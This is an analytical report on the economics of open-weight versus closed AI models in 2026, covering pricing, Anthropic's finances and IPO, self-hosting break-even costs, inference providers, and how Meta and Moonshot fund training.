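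A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in quality. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already reached 60. By September 1 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader, according to Mozilla. The difference in points matters to a customer choosing a model today, while the lag in months matters more to a developer trying to recover its training costs.

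Epoch's data also support Lambert's view that catching up is cheaper than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using roughly a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, and some of the saving reflects better methods that OpenAI could use too.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, but that K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If so, closed developers' sales before the middle of 2026 are poor evidence about competition from a good free model, because customers did not yet have one.

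### List prices and the cost of finished work

On July 17, the day after Moonshot announced K3, a million output tokens cost $50 on Claude Mythos 5, $30 on GPT-5.6 Sol, $25 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $15 on K3, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Several closed models cost less than K3: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ($12), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5 ($6 each), and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 ($4.25). Anthropic would therefore face pressure to cut its prices even if nobody published weights.

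PitchBook argues that the price of a token reveals almost nothing about the price of a finished task. An agent may take many steps to do the work, and it sometimes fails. If somebody checks every attempt and the agent tries again after each failure, then on average

cost per finished task = (running cost per attempt + checking cost per attempt) ÷ success rate.

Open models are closer substitutes for closed ones when checking the results costs little, as with code that has good automatic tests. Suppose an open model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a closed one costs $3 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If software can check the results for free, a finished task costs an average of $1.67 with the open model and $3.75 with the closed one. If a person has to spend $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the averages are $18.33 with the open model and $16.25 with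 the closed one.

Savings vary widely in comparisons of actual costs. K3's list price for output is half of Sol's, but K3 cost only 29 percent less to run on the tests that Taboga cited. In Harvey's legal test, a finished task cost $5.60 with the adapted Kimi model and $68 with Opus. A firm without Harvey's expertise in adapting models might not save as much.

### Price changes after open releases

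Eleven days after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for its older o1. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of the stronger o3 by 80 percent. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 that November at $25, a third of the price of Opus 4.1. The timing fits with open models pushing down the prices of closed ones, but OpenAI had announced o3-mini a month before R1, and it attributed the o3 cut to more efficient serving. Google was also competing for the same customers.

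Closed developers have so far been able to charge more for new capabilities, although open models have stayed only a few months behind. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in August 2025, and less than a year later Sol cost three times as much. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of capability has fallen. According to Mozilla, the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 costs roughly one-sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier, which works out to a fall of about two-thirds a year.

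Open-weight developers can raise prices too. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Other companies can host DeepSeek's models, so customers should switch to them after a large increase unless those companies are also short of chips. The increase therefore fits Stratechery's argument that scarce computing power is keeping prices up.

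### A price ceiling without customers

Nick Patience argued that open-weight models could set prices without winning market share. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $1 million a year. Doing the same work with K3, an open-weight model, would cost $400,000 for access and $250,000 to adapt the model, check its answers and keep it running, or $650,000 in total. The bank thinks Claude's better work is worth an extra $200,000, so Anthropic can charge at most $850,000. If Anthropic cuts its price by $150,000, the bank stays and every token still goes through Claude. Anthropic's serving costs are unchanged, so the whole discount comes out of its gross profit.

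Switching costs raise this ceiling. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Claude Code is so deeply embedded in large companies' software and compliance processes that they won't switch just because a rival scores higher on benchmarks. It adds that open models from Meta and DeepSeek lack the integration and support needed to keep the biggest customers. In the bank's case, that would mean spending more than $250,000 on the move.

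Anthropic's accounts show some discounting. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is around 3.5 percent of what third-quarter revenue would have been without these reductions, assuming customers had used Claude just as much. The figure doesn't show how much of the discounting was due to pressure from open models rather than from OpenAI and Google. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company has also been offering businesses cheaper tokens in exchange for multi-year contracts with minimum spending.

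### Whose use the rankings count

The best-known usage rankings come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. In August 2026, eight of the ten models used most on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. DeepSeek overtook Google that month in the number of text requests, ending Google's 51-week run in first place.

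OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably care more about price than most buyers. The rankings leave out ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, as well as businesses that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, which together make up most of the market for closed models. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenRouter therefore overstates the importance of open models, although it also undercounts their use because it misses those that companies run on their own servers.

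Open models' share of tokens overstates their share of revenue because they are usually cheaper. If customers bought equal numbers of output tokens from K3 and Fable 5 at list prices, K3 would account for 23 percent of the spending.

In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 percent of developers used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. These figures count all users equally, whether they tried an open model on a weekend project or ran a bank's software on one. Projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Seventeen percent of respondents named poor model performance as a challenge, fewer than named computing costs, security or maintenance.

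Closed developers have a much larger share in surveys of business spending. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that open models accounted for 11 percent of enterprise use, down from 19 percent a year earlier. According to PitchBook, Claude Code has 54 percent of enterprise coding. But the Menlo survey came out more than seven months before K3, and large companies can take that long to change suppliers.

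Some of Anthropic's customers were complaining about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that a consultant's client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Even so, by the end of September more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, compared with 950 a year earlier, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Anthropic may still have lost some work to open models, because a customer can move its easy tasks to one and spend more on Claude overall.

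### Anthropic's margins

Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded its $4.6 billion revenue for all of 2025. The table combines Nolan's figures with those in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter operating loss and adjusted margin are calculated from the half-year totals. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

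| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | n/a | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion. That is a gross margin of about 85 percent, the same figure given in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. With a margin that wide, open models had probably not yet forced prices down close to running costs. But the half-year ended two weeks before Moonshot announced K3, so these figures don't show whether K3 has lowered prices since.

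Most of Anthropic's computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that total for the half-year. Even if the entire $2.4 billion cost of revenue was computing, about $6.5 billion remains, presumably mostly for training and research. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the company's total computing expense and probably includes salaries and other research costs.

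On these figures, halving prices would have threatened Anthropic's training budget. With the same use, its gross profit would have been $5.7 billion instead of $13.9 billion, less than the $6.5 billion it spent on other computing. Earning the original gross profit at half the price would have required selling about 2.4 times as many tokens. If Anthropic had cut its prices by 70 percent, matching K3's discount to Fable 5, it would have needed to sell 5.7 times as many, and it could not have found the chips to serve them. Anthropic can afford the discounts it has given so far, but its research depends on keeping most of its price premium.

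Computing costs hurt Anthropic's third-quarter results more than price cuts did. The company attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power it had to buy on short-term contracts, at much higher rates than in its multi-year deals, and to $2.0 billion of donation-matching charges. The $600 million in price cuts still mattered because the operating margin is much thinner than the gross margin. Without the cuts, and with the same usage, Anthropic would have roughly broken even, and its adjusted margin would have been nearly 18 percent instead of 15. This estimate is an upper limit on the effect of the cuts, since lower prices presumably increased usage.

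Demand from companies that host open-weight models may have helped raise the price of short-term computing, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth on users' dislike of several Opus models, concerns about how Fable retains data and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and says the summer season may also have contributed. He does not mention open models as a cause. Kai Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. If Anthropic lost sales to a closed competitor such as OpenAI, some of the lost margin could still pay for frontier training there, whereas sales lost to companies hosting K3 would not pay for such training.

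Lorica reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This agrees with Dean Ball's description of a short period in which to recover training costs. But customers may have left the older models for Anthropic's newer ones, in which case the company's own releases shortened the period more than free copies did. Either way, Anthropic can't easily stop training. Lorica thinks cutting research might improve margins for a while but would give competitors an opening.

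### Funding before and after K3

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. On November 18, four months after K3, it priced its IPO above the expected range. The price of $83 per share raised its valuation to $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17 percent higher on their first day of trading, although US share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

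Anthropic could not have sold shares at this price if K3 had convinced investors that frontier models would soon earn nothing. The sale is stronger evidence than the thinly traded futures that Taboga used, because buyers invested tens of billions of dollars after reading the accounts. K3 could still have had a smaller effect, since the high valuation doesn't show what Anthropic would be worth if K3 did not exist. In late October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, so investors had lowered their estimates before the sale. The weaker third quarter is a more obvious reason for this than open models, which had been in the news since July.

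OpenAI is harder to assess because it has not published full accounts. It had revenue of $4.3 billion and research and development costs of $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025, according to press reports that year of figures it gave shareholders. It raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in a round that closed in March 2026. Its talks with Nvidia about guaranteeing the Ohio data center came after K3, but the project was so large that lenders might have asked for a guarantee even without K3.

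### Promises to buy computing power

Anthropic has committed to spend far more money than it has raised. By early November its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with some contracts running for many years. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the amendment a week later. Anthropic was therefore still adding computing commitments more than three months after K3, which is evidence against an immediate slowdown in its plans.

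At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The share sale added to that, though the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that existing shareholders would also sell shares and keep the proceeds. Anthropic must therefore pay for most of its commitments out of future revenue or new funding.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than Anthropic has. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 percent ($441 billion) of the $630 billion in contracts he examined. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, and many can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Anthropic warns in the filing that it may have to lower its token prices.

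These contracts would delay the slowdown that Ball predicts and could make it more abrupt. If K3's successors halved Anthropic's margin next year, the company would still have to pay for most of the chips it has reserved. It could use them to train models, serve customers at lower prices or rent out spare capacity, and training might continue at full speed while the cash lasted. The lost margin would matter more when Anthropic next raised money from investors or signed a new contract.

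## Who buys the hardware that runs open models

So far, few businesses seem to have bought servers to run open-weight models themselves, though the popular version of the hardware prediction is that many will. They hold back mainly because a server that only one company uses is idle most of the time. Inference providers can keep their chips much busier, and some have begun to buy chips after years of renting them.

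### imec's 64 coding tasks

For aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), the benchmarking team at imec, a Belgian chip research institute, tested what a software team gets if it gives up its usual closed model. They gave the same 64 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of realistic programming problems, to commercial services and to models on hardware ranging from one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, to eight-GPU servers.

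A smaller open model that fits on one GPU solved about a third of the tasks. GLM-5.2, the largest open model in the original test, solved as many as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but needed a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The team added results for Kimi K3 on July 29.

| | Hardware | Tasks solved | Simultaneous sessions | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 B200 GPUs | 62.5% | 24 | 26 minutes |
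| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 GPUs | 86.4% | 16 | 38 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's service | 62.5% | n/a | about 5 minutes |

The time for Claude follows from the team's estimate that K3 was roughly eight times slower. A programmer used to waiting five minutes would notice the difference, but it matters less for work an agent does overnight.

K3 was too large for the B200 server, so the team ran it on B300 chips, which have more memory and cost about 20 percent more. Running K3 takes so much memory that Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, expected memory makers to be the big winners however the competition between open and closed models turns out.

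K3's 24-point lead over Opus on SWE-Bench Pro is weak evidence that it is the better programmer. The team warned that K3's training data may have included the tasks, in which case K3 could have memorized some answers.

The team advised that companies should probably not buy GPUs to save money. They thought better reasons were having data that has to stay on site and wanting a service that nobody else can limit.

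### How busy a server has to be

An owned server costs nearly the same whether it is working or idle. Programmers use AI most in the morning and mid-afternoon and hardly at all overnight, so a company has to buy enough hardware for the busiest hour and pay for it all day. imec's team cites published data that put average GPU use at 15 to 22 percent for servers running companies' internal developer tools. The team thinks even well-run servers of this kind rarely exceed 25 to 35 percent.

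Whether owning beats paying per token depends on this percentage:

break-even share of busy hours = (server cost per hour × hours needed for the tasks) ÷ price of the same solved tasks from a paid service.

Most of the numbers come from aistack's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a follow-up experiment on the same 64 tasks. A harness is the software that lets a model read files, run tests and decide when to stop. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses that can also work with open models. aistack estimated that the 64 tasks would cost about $98 at Anthropic's token prices. Opus solved 40 of them, so each solved task would cost about $2.45.

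Cosine, a company that sells coding agents, estimates that owning a server with eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips costs about £167,000 a year, including the purchase price spread over three years, electricity, cooling and support. At $1.35 to the pound, that is $3.22 per GPU per hour. The follow-up used a rental price of $4.54.

With the Codex harness, the open model GLM-5.3-Flash finished the tasks in 1.26 hours on four H200s and solved 33. Anthropic would charge about $81 for 33 solved tasks. Owning four GPUs costs $12.88 an hour, or $16 for the run, which is 20 percent of Anthropic's price. A company would save money by owning the GPUs if it kept them busy more than a fifth of the time. The table repeats the calculation for two other combinations, and for a company that rents the GPUs around the clock.

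| Model and harness | H200 GPUs | Tasks solved | Break-even if owned | Break-even if rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B with Codex | 1 | 31 | 9% | 12% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash with Codex | 4 | 33 | 20% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash with Claude Code | 4 | 32 | 41% | 57% |

The four-GPU server with Codex breaks even at about the level of use that companies reach, so it could easily save or lose money. With Claude Code, the same model takes twice as long, and even a well-run server would probably lose money. Qwen on one GPU looks like good value. It also shows how quickly small models are improving, since the best single-GPU model in July solved only a third of the tasks.

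These percentages are rough. The calculation includes only server time in the cost of a failed task, although a programmer may have to finish the work. But Qwen's server used on average less than a third of the memory set aside for ongoing sessions, so it could probably have handled more sessions at once, which would lower the break-even point. imec's team later warned on the aistack website that the test environment affects coding scores.

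Whether GLM-5.2, which matched Opus, is cheaper to run depends on the price of the hardware. If the server handles 16 tasks at a time and each takes 26 minutes, all 64 take about 1.7 hours. The cloud company Verda charges $9.14 an hour for each B200 in its on-demand clusters. At that price the run would cost $127, more than Anthropic's $98, even if the server were never idle. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* uses a retail price of $2.60, at which the run costs $36 and the server breaks even if it is busy 37 percent of the time. Verda's price includes fast connections between servers, which a company with one server doesn't need, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

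Estimates of when owning hardware costs less than renting it vary just as widely. Lyceum, which rents out GPUs, uses a Lenovo list price of $833,806 for a server with eight H100 chips and calculates that it must run about 21 hours a day for five years before owning it costs less than renting by the hour. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* puts an eight-H100 system at $240,000, which lowers the break-even point in Lyceum's formula to about six hours a day. Neither figure includes staff costs.

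A business can also pay an inference provider per token to run the same open model, with no charge for idle hours. This option is the main competition for an owned server because the provider's price is usually well below Anthropic's. The consultancy ML6 argues that these providers' aggressive pricing leaves self-hosting cheaper only for specific high-volume work. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly concludes that a company's own cluster suits heavy, steady use, while the cloud suits small or changing workloads.

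Inference providers also have the advantage that they can serve customers in different time zones, as imec's Wouter Van den Bosch explained at a November conference. *Your AI can run on a plane* (Bart, 2026) quotes his advice that companies first find out which departments use the most tokens and for what. A company that does this might move one coding workflow to its own hardware and leave the rest with a commercial service.

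### How many businesses run their own models

Few companies spend enough on AI to justify buying a server instead. The server in Cosine's estimate costs about $225,000 a year. DoiT, a cloud-services company, spends an average of $2,200 a month on Claude Code for each of its developers, and at that rate about nine developers would cost as much as the server. But according to imec's first article, the median employee uses only about $140 of AI a year through paid interfaces, and the 90th percentile is near $7,300. At the median rate, a company would need about 1,600 employees to spend as much as the server costs.

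Surveys are a poor guide to self-hosting because they often cover which models people use but not who owns the chips. Mozilla found that 79 percent of developers use open models, but that figure doesn't show how many run them on company hardware. Interviews suggest the number is small. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Scott Likens, PwC's chief AI engineer, said that open models were among clients' top three topics of conversation but "I don't see it at scale at this point". Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, described the growth in business spending on open models as "marginal but meaningful", with spikes after well-publicized Chinese releases.

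Those interviews date from August, a month after K3's release, when many companies were still testing. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear was working out which requests open models could handle more cheaply. The security company Tanium found that an open model from Thinking Machines matched closed ones on some tasks, but it did not yet know how it would govern the model's use or whether customers would accept Chinese models.

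Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that the most interested businesses are banks and healthcare companies, which want to keep regulated data on their own systems, and companies with a successful AI product, which want to make it cheaper to run. The companies with AI products have less reason to own hardware, since an inference provider can also lower their costs.

Sellers and advisers disagree about how much cost matters. Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of the server maker Oxide, says in *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute* (Knight, 2026) that economics is the main reason companies bring AI work in-house, closely followed by control over where the models run. ML6 and imec both put control ahead of savings. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Cantrill's customers are already large enough to want their own servers, and Knight reports that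 much of the work they bring in-house runs on ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

The Swiss cloud company cloudscale (2026) tried self-hosting for data privacy. Its engineers ran coding agents for several weeks on a virtual machine with one GPU. They concluded that self-hosting works but leaves the user to handle complexity that a hosted service hides. In an interview published by Sacra, a research firm, a robotics company described similar work, including power, cooling, repairs and scheduling. The company said buying makes sense when the monthly GPU bill reaches the high six or seven figures, far more than the sums in the table suggest.

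### AI servers sold outside the largest cloud companies

If businesses were buying large numbers of servers for open models, chip and server makers should be selling more to customers other than the cloud giants, but the makers' accounts don't isolate those sales well. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $75.2 billion in the three months to April 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. In February 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. The other half includes sales to Meta, specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, AI developers, governments and ordinary businesses.

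Dell's figures have the same problem. The company took $12.3 billion of orders for AI servers in the three months to October 2025, but its customers include CoreWeave and xAI. One order from either could exceed the purchases of hundreds of banks or hospitals. Like the earlier figures, Dell's also predate K3, so they can't show whether K3 led businesses to buy hardware.

Self-hosting could become common among large companies and still add little to total spending on AI hardware. CloudRift puts a system with eight B200 chips at $375,000. If ten thousand businesses each bought one in the same quarter, they would spend $3.75 billion, about 5 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to April.

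Investors expect some growth in this market. Oxide raised $445 million in October 2026 to make more of its server racks. But its racks also run older business software for customers unhappy with price changes at VMware, whose software many companies use to share servers between programs. Those customers could increase Oxide's sales even if nobody published another open model.

### Why inference providers began to buy chips

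Use of open models has grown much faster at services that route requests to hosted models. Open models' share of the tokens passing through the AI gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company, rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Like OpenRouter's rankings, the figure overstates the change among businesses in general, but it shows that many developers adopted open models without buying hardware.

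Fireworks says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day. Activant Capital, an investment firm, calculates that this is about nine times OpenRouter's volume, and estimates that OpenRouter handles 5 to 10 percent of the world's total. If these figures were all correct, Fireworks would handle between 45 and 90 percent of all AI use, which is implausible given how many people OpenAI, Google and Anthropic serve. At least one of the figures must be wrong, but Fireworks is probably still a large buyer of computing power.

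Until recently, Fireworks rented most of its computing power. Sacra's *Fireworks' Software-First Inference Model* describes how the company leased chips from several cloud companies and earned its margin from software that gets more tokens out of each chip. Renting spared Fireworks the cost of owning GPUs, and customers could add a new open model to a product within hours.

Sacra's *Managed Inference Reduces Rack Buyers* argues that managed inference services take away future hardware customers, such as start-ups with uneven demand that might otherwise grow into companies that buy servers. Baseten, another inference provider, offers single-customer deployments, so regulated businesses can also avoid buying racks while keeping their work separate. This leaves rack sellers with a small group of customers who have enormous volumes and a strong need for speed and control.

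The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some inference companies that used to own no chips have started buying them because they were finding it harder to rent enough capacity for their customers. These companies need chips to meet their customers' demand for open models, but that demand doesn't explain why they are buying chips rather than renting them.

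Owning GPUs may suit providers even after the shortage ends. At the H200 prices in the break-even calculation, owning costs less than renting by the hour once the GPUs are busy 71 percent of the time. A provider with customers around the world might reach that level, but a company whose staff all work the same hours would not. A provider that owns its GPUs must pay for them even if customers leave or a newer chip makes the GPUs uncompetitive. If it rents instead, the cloud company carries much of that risk.

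### New purchases and relocated ones

When an inference provider buys chips instead of renting them, the spending moves from a cloud company's accounts to the provider's. This may not increase the total number of chips, particularly while Nvidia can sell all it makes. A study of the cloud giants' capital spending would therefore miss some of the hardware that runs open models, and a study of the providers' purchases would count some of the relocated spending as new demand.

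Moving work out of Claude can raise or lower spending on hardware. At DoiT's average bill, Claude costs an employer $528,000 a year for twenty developers. At Anthropic's 85 percent gross margin, about $79,000 of that pays for serving them. If the employer replaced Claude with the server in Cosine's estimate, it would spend $225,000 a year on computing, nearly three times what Anthropic spends, and still save about $300,000. Much of the increase comes from the server's idle hours. Low use makes self-hosting less attractive to businesses, but those that still do it buy more hardware for the same work.

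A smaller machine would have the opposite effect. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Replacing Claude Code with a local LLM for 20 devs*, a manufacturer described a plan to replace about €440,000 a year of Claude Code spending with roughly €40,000 of hardware, sending only the hardest requests to Opus. At the same gross margin, serving the manufacturer's developers costs Anthropic about €66,000 a year. If the new hardware lasted three years, it would cost about €13,000 a year before electricity, so the plan would reduce both hardware spending and Anthropic's revenue. The manufacturer was still asking whether anyone had made such a system work for 15 to 20 developers at once.

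Some self-hosting doesn't lead to a hardware purchase. cloudscale ran its trial on a type of GPU machine that it already offered to customers. The software company Seibert Group ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on its own service beside Claude Code for a day. It used the open model for the website's interface and Claude for the database, permissions and rules about money. An arrangement like this can increase computing use without greatly reducing what the company pays Anthropic.

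The effect of data rules on hardware purchases is harder to separate from the effect of open weights. A hospital may buy a server because it can't send patient records to an outside company, but it also needs a model it can run there. If the hospital would not have used AI otherwise, its purchase is new spending that depends on open weights. If it could have used a closed model through an approved cloud service, open weights changed only where the computing took place.

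Shortages can also keep businesses from buying hardware. The research firm Analysys Mason (2026) lists high prices caused by scarce memory and GPUs among the obstacles to leaving paid services. It suggests that companies such as Anthropic could keep customers by selling dedicated capacity in advance, with costs similar to those of owning a server. Customers would get a more predictable bill, and Anthropic would keep the margin that might help pay for its next model.

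## How publishers of open weights pay for their own training

If publishing weights gives away the return on a training run, publishers should train less, stop publishing or find money elsewhere. The blog post *Open Weight Durability*, by a supporter of open models, argues that these models almost certainly don't pay for themselves at any company that releases them. It attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, the prestige of publishing, lax regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. Meta can pay for training out of its huge advertising business, which Moonshot lacks.

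### Meta, from Llama to Muse

Meta gave researchers the first Llama model in February 2023 and published Llama 2 for commercial use that July. A year later it published Llama 3.1 405B, which cost about $170 million to train, according to Stanford's AI Index. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that because Meta didn't rely on selling access to models, releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (Fortune, 2025).

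PPC Land reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. At that rate, Meta takes in the AI Index figure of $170 million in a little over six hours. That figure leaves out a lot, including failed experiments, but even a program ten times as expensive would have cost less than three days of advertising revenue.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Meta later admitted that it had raised some benchmark scores by testing specialized versions it never released, according to Fortune (2026). It also held back Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. That summer Meta moved its AI work into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it published.

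The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* notes that it was also Meta's first model without open weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). By July, Meta was selling access to its models for the first time, at prices that *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as a challenge to competitors.

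On August 5 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model. Five days later it promised to publish that model's weights and released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under a permissive license. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) interpreted this as a way to get Meta's AI onto computers Meta doesn't control.

In October Meta launched Muse Wonder, its best model so far, and kept its weights closed. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the open model is Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, it was ten weeks old when published, and Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder.

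According to *Open Weight Durability*, Meta promotes open weights when it is behind and stops publishing them when it seems to be ahead. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed roughly fits this pattern, since the model brought it close to the leading developers. The October releases fit less well, because Meta published a large model in the same week it launched a stronger closed one. Meta now publishes models a step below its best, as OpenAI and Google do.

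This suggests that Meta expects to lose something by publishing its best model, though not necessarily money. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI group, cited security as well as performance. Concern about either misuse or revenue could explain why Meta keeps Wonder closed.

Meta has not been training less, however. It raised its capital-spending plans during 2026 and produced its strongest models after it stopped publishing everything.

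Meta charges for access to its closed models, and the license for Muse Spark Open lets it charge some users of that model too. Lambert says companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate agreement to use Muse Spark Open in their products, though he expects many to ignore the terms. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, wrote that neither the closed Muse Wonder nor the published Muse Spark Open earns Meta anything directly, which is a little too strong.

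Zuckerberg's August essay *The Future is for Everyone* describes another possible source of income. He wants to offer free AI to billions of people and auction extra computing power. Meta would then earn the most when chips were scarce, whether or not anyone could download its models.

### Moonshot's investors

Moonshot has no advertising business, so it depends on sales and investors. Its annual recurring revenue, which is current sales projected over a year, was $200 million in April 2026 and $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). In May it raised more than $2 billion, over six years of sales at the June rate.

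Moonshot closed another round in July at a valuation of $30 billion, according to a source in Jiang (2026), *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*. By September investors valued the company at $50 billion. The July valuation was about 100 times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, whereas Anthropic's valuation at its IPO was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

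Moonshot was growing faster than Anthropic, so a higher multiple isn't surprising. But its practice of publishing its models clearly didn't deter investors. Some may be betting that Moonshot will stop. *Open Weight Durability* doubts that a Chinese developer would publish a model that beat Claude and GPT.

Moonshot has filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, expects the listing in the first quarter of 2027. Moonshot was already preparing to list before K3, so the model's success did not prompt the plan, although it probably raised the price. Investors are willing to pay for open-weight training, but on a much smaller scale, since the $3 billion would be less than 4 percent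 of what Anthropic raised in its own listing.

Moonshot had too few chips to serve new subscribers in July, and it is now trying to earn money from other companies that host K3 on their own chips. China Money Network reports that Moonshot has been discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Revenue sharing would weaken the effect that Ball described. Suppose a host spends $4 to serve a million tokens and owes Moonshot 20 percent of its sales. Competition can push the price no lower than $5, at which the host keeps $4 to cover its costs and Moonshot gets $1 toward training. Closed developers would also face a slightly more expensive competitor. But K3's license exempts hosts below its $20 million threshold, and their prices could limit what larger hosts charge.

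Similar terms are spreading to other open models, but it isn't clear that they bring in much money. Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* in December that outsiders still needed to learn from the developers whether revenue sharing was working. He considered revenue sharing's success crucial to whether the current wave of open models would last.

### How much computing power goes into open models

If publishing makes training harder to pay for, open-weight developers should use less computing power per model than closed ones. A common approximation is

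training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which only 104.2 billion are active, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for several large models, in trillions of trillions of operations.

| Released | Model | Weights | Training operations |
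|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Closed | 21 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Open | 0.8 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Closed | 50 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 38 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | Open | 3.4 |
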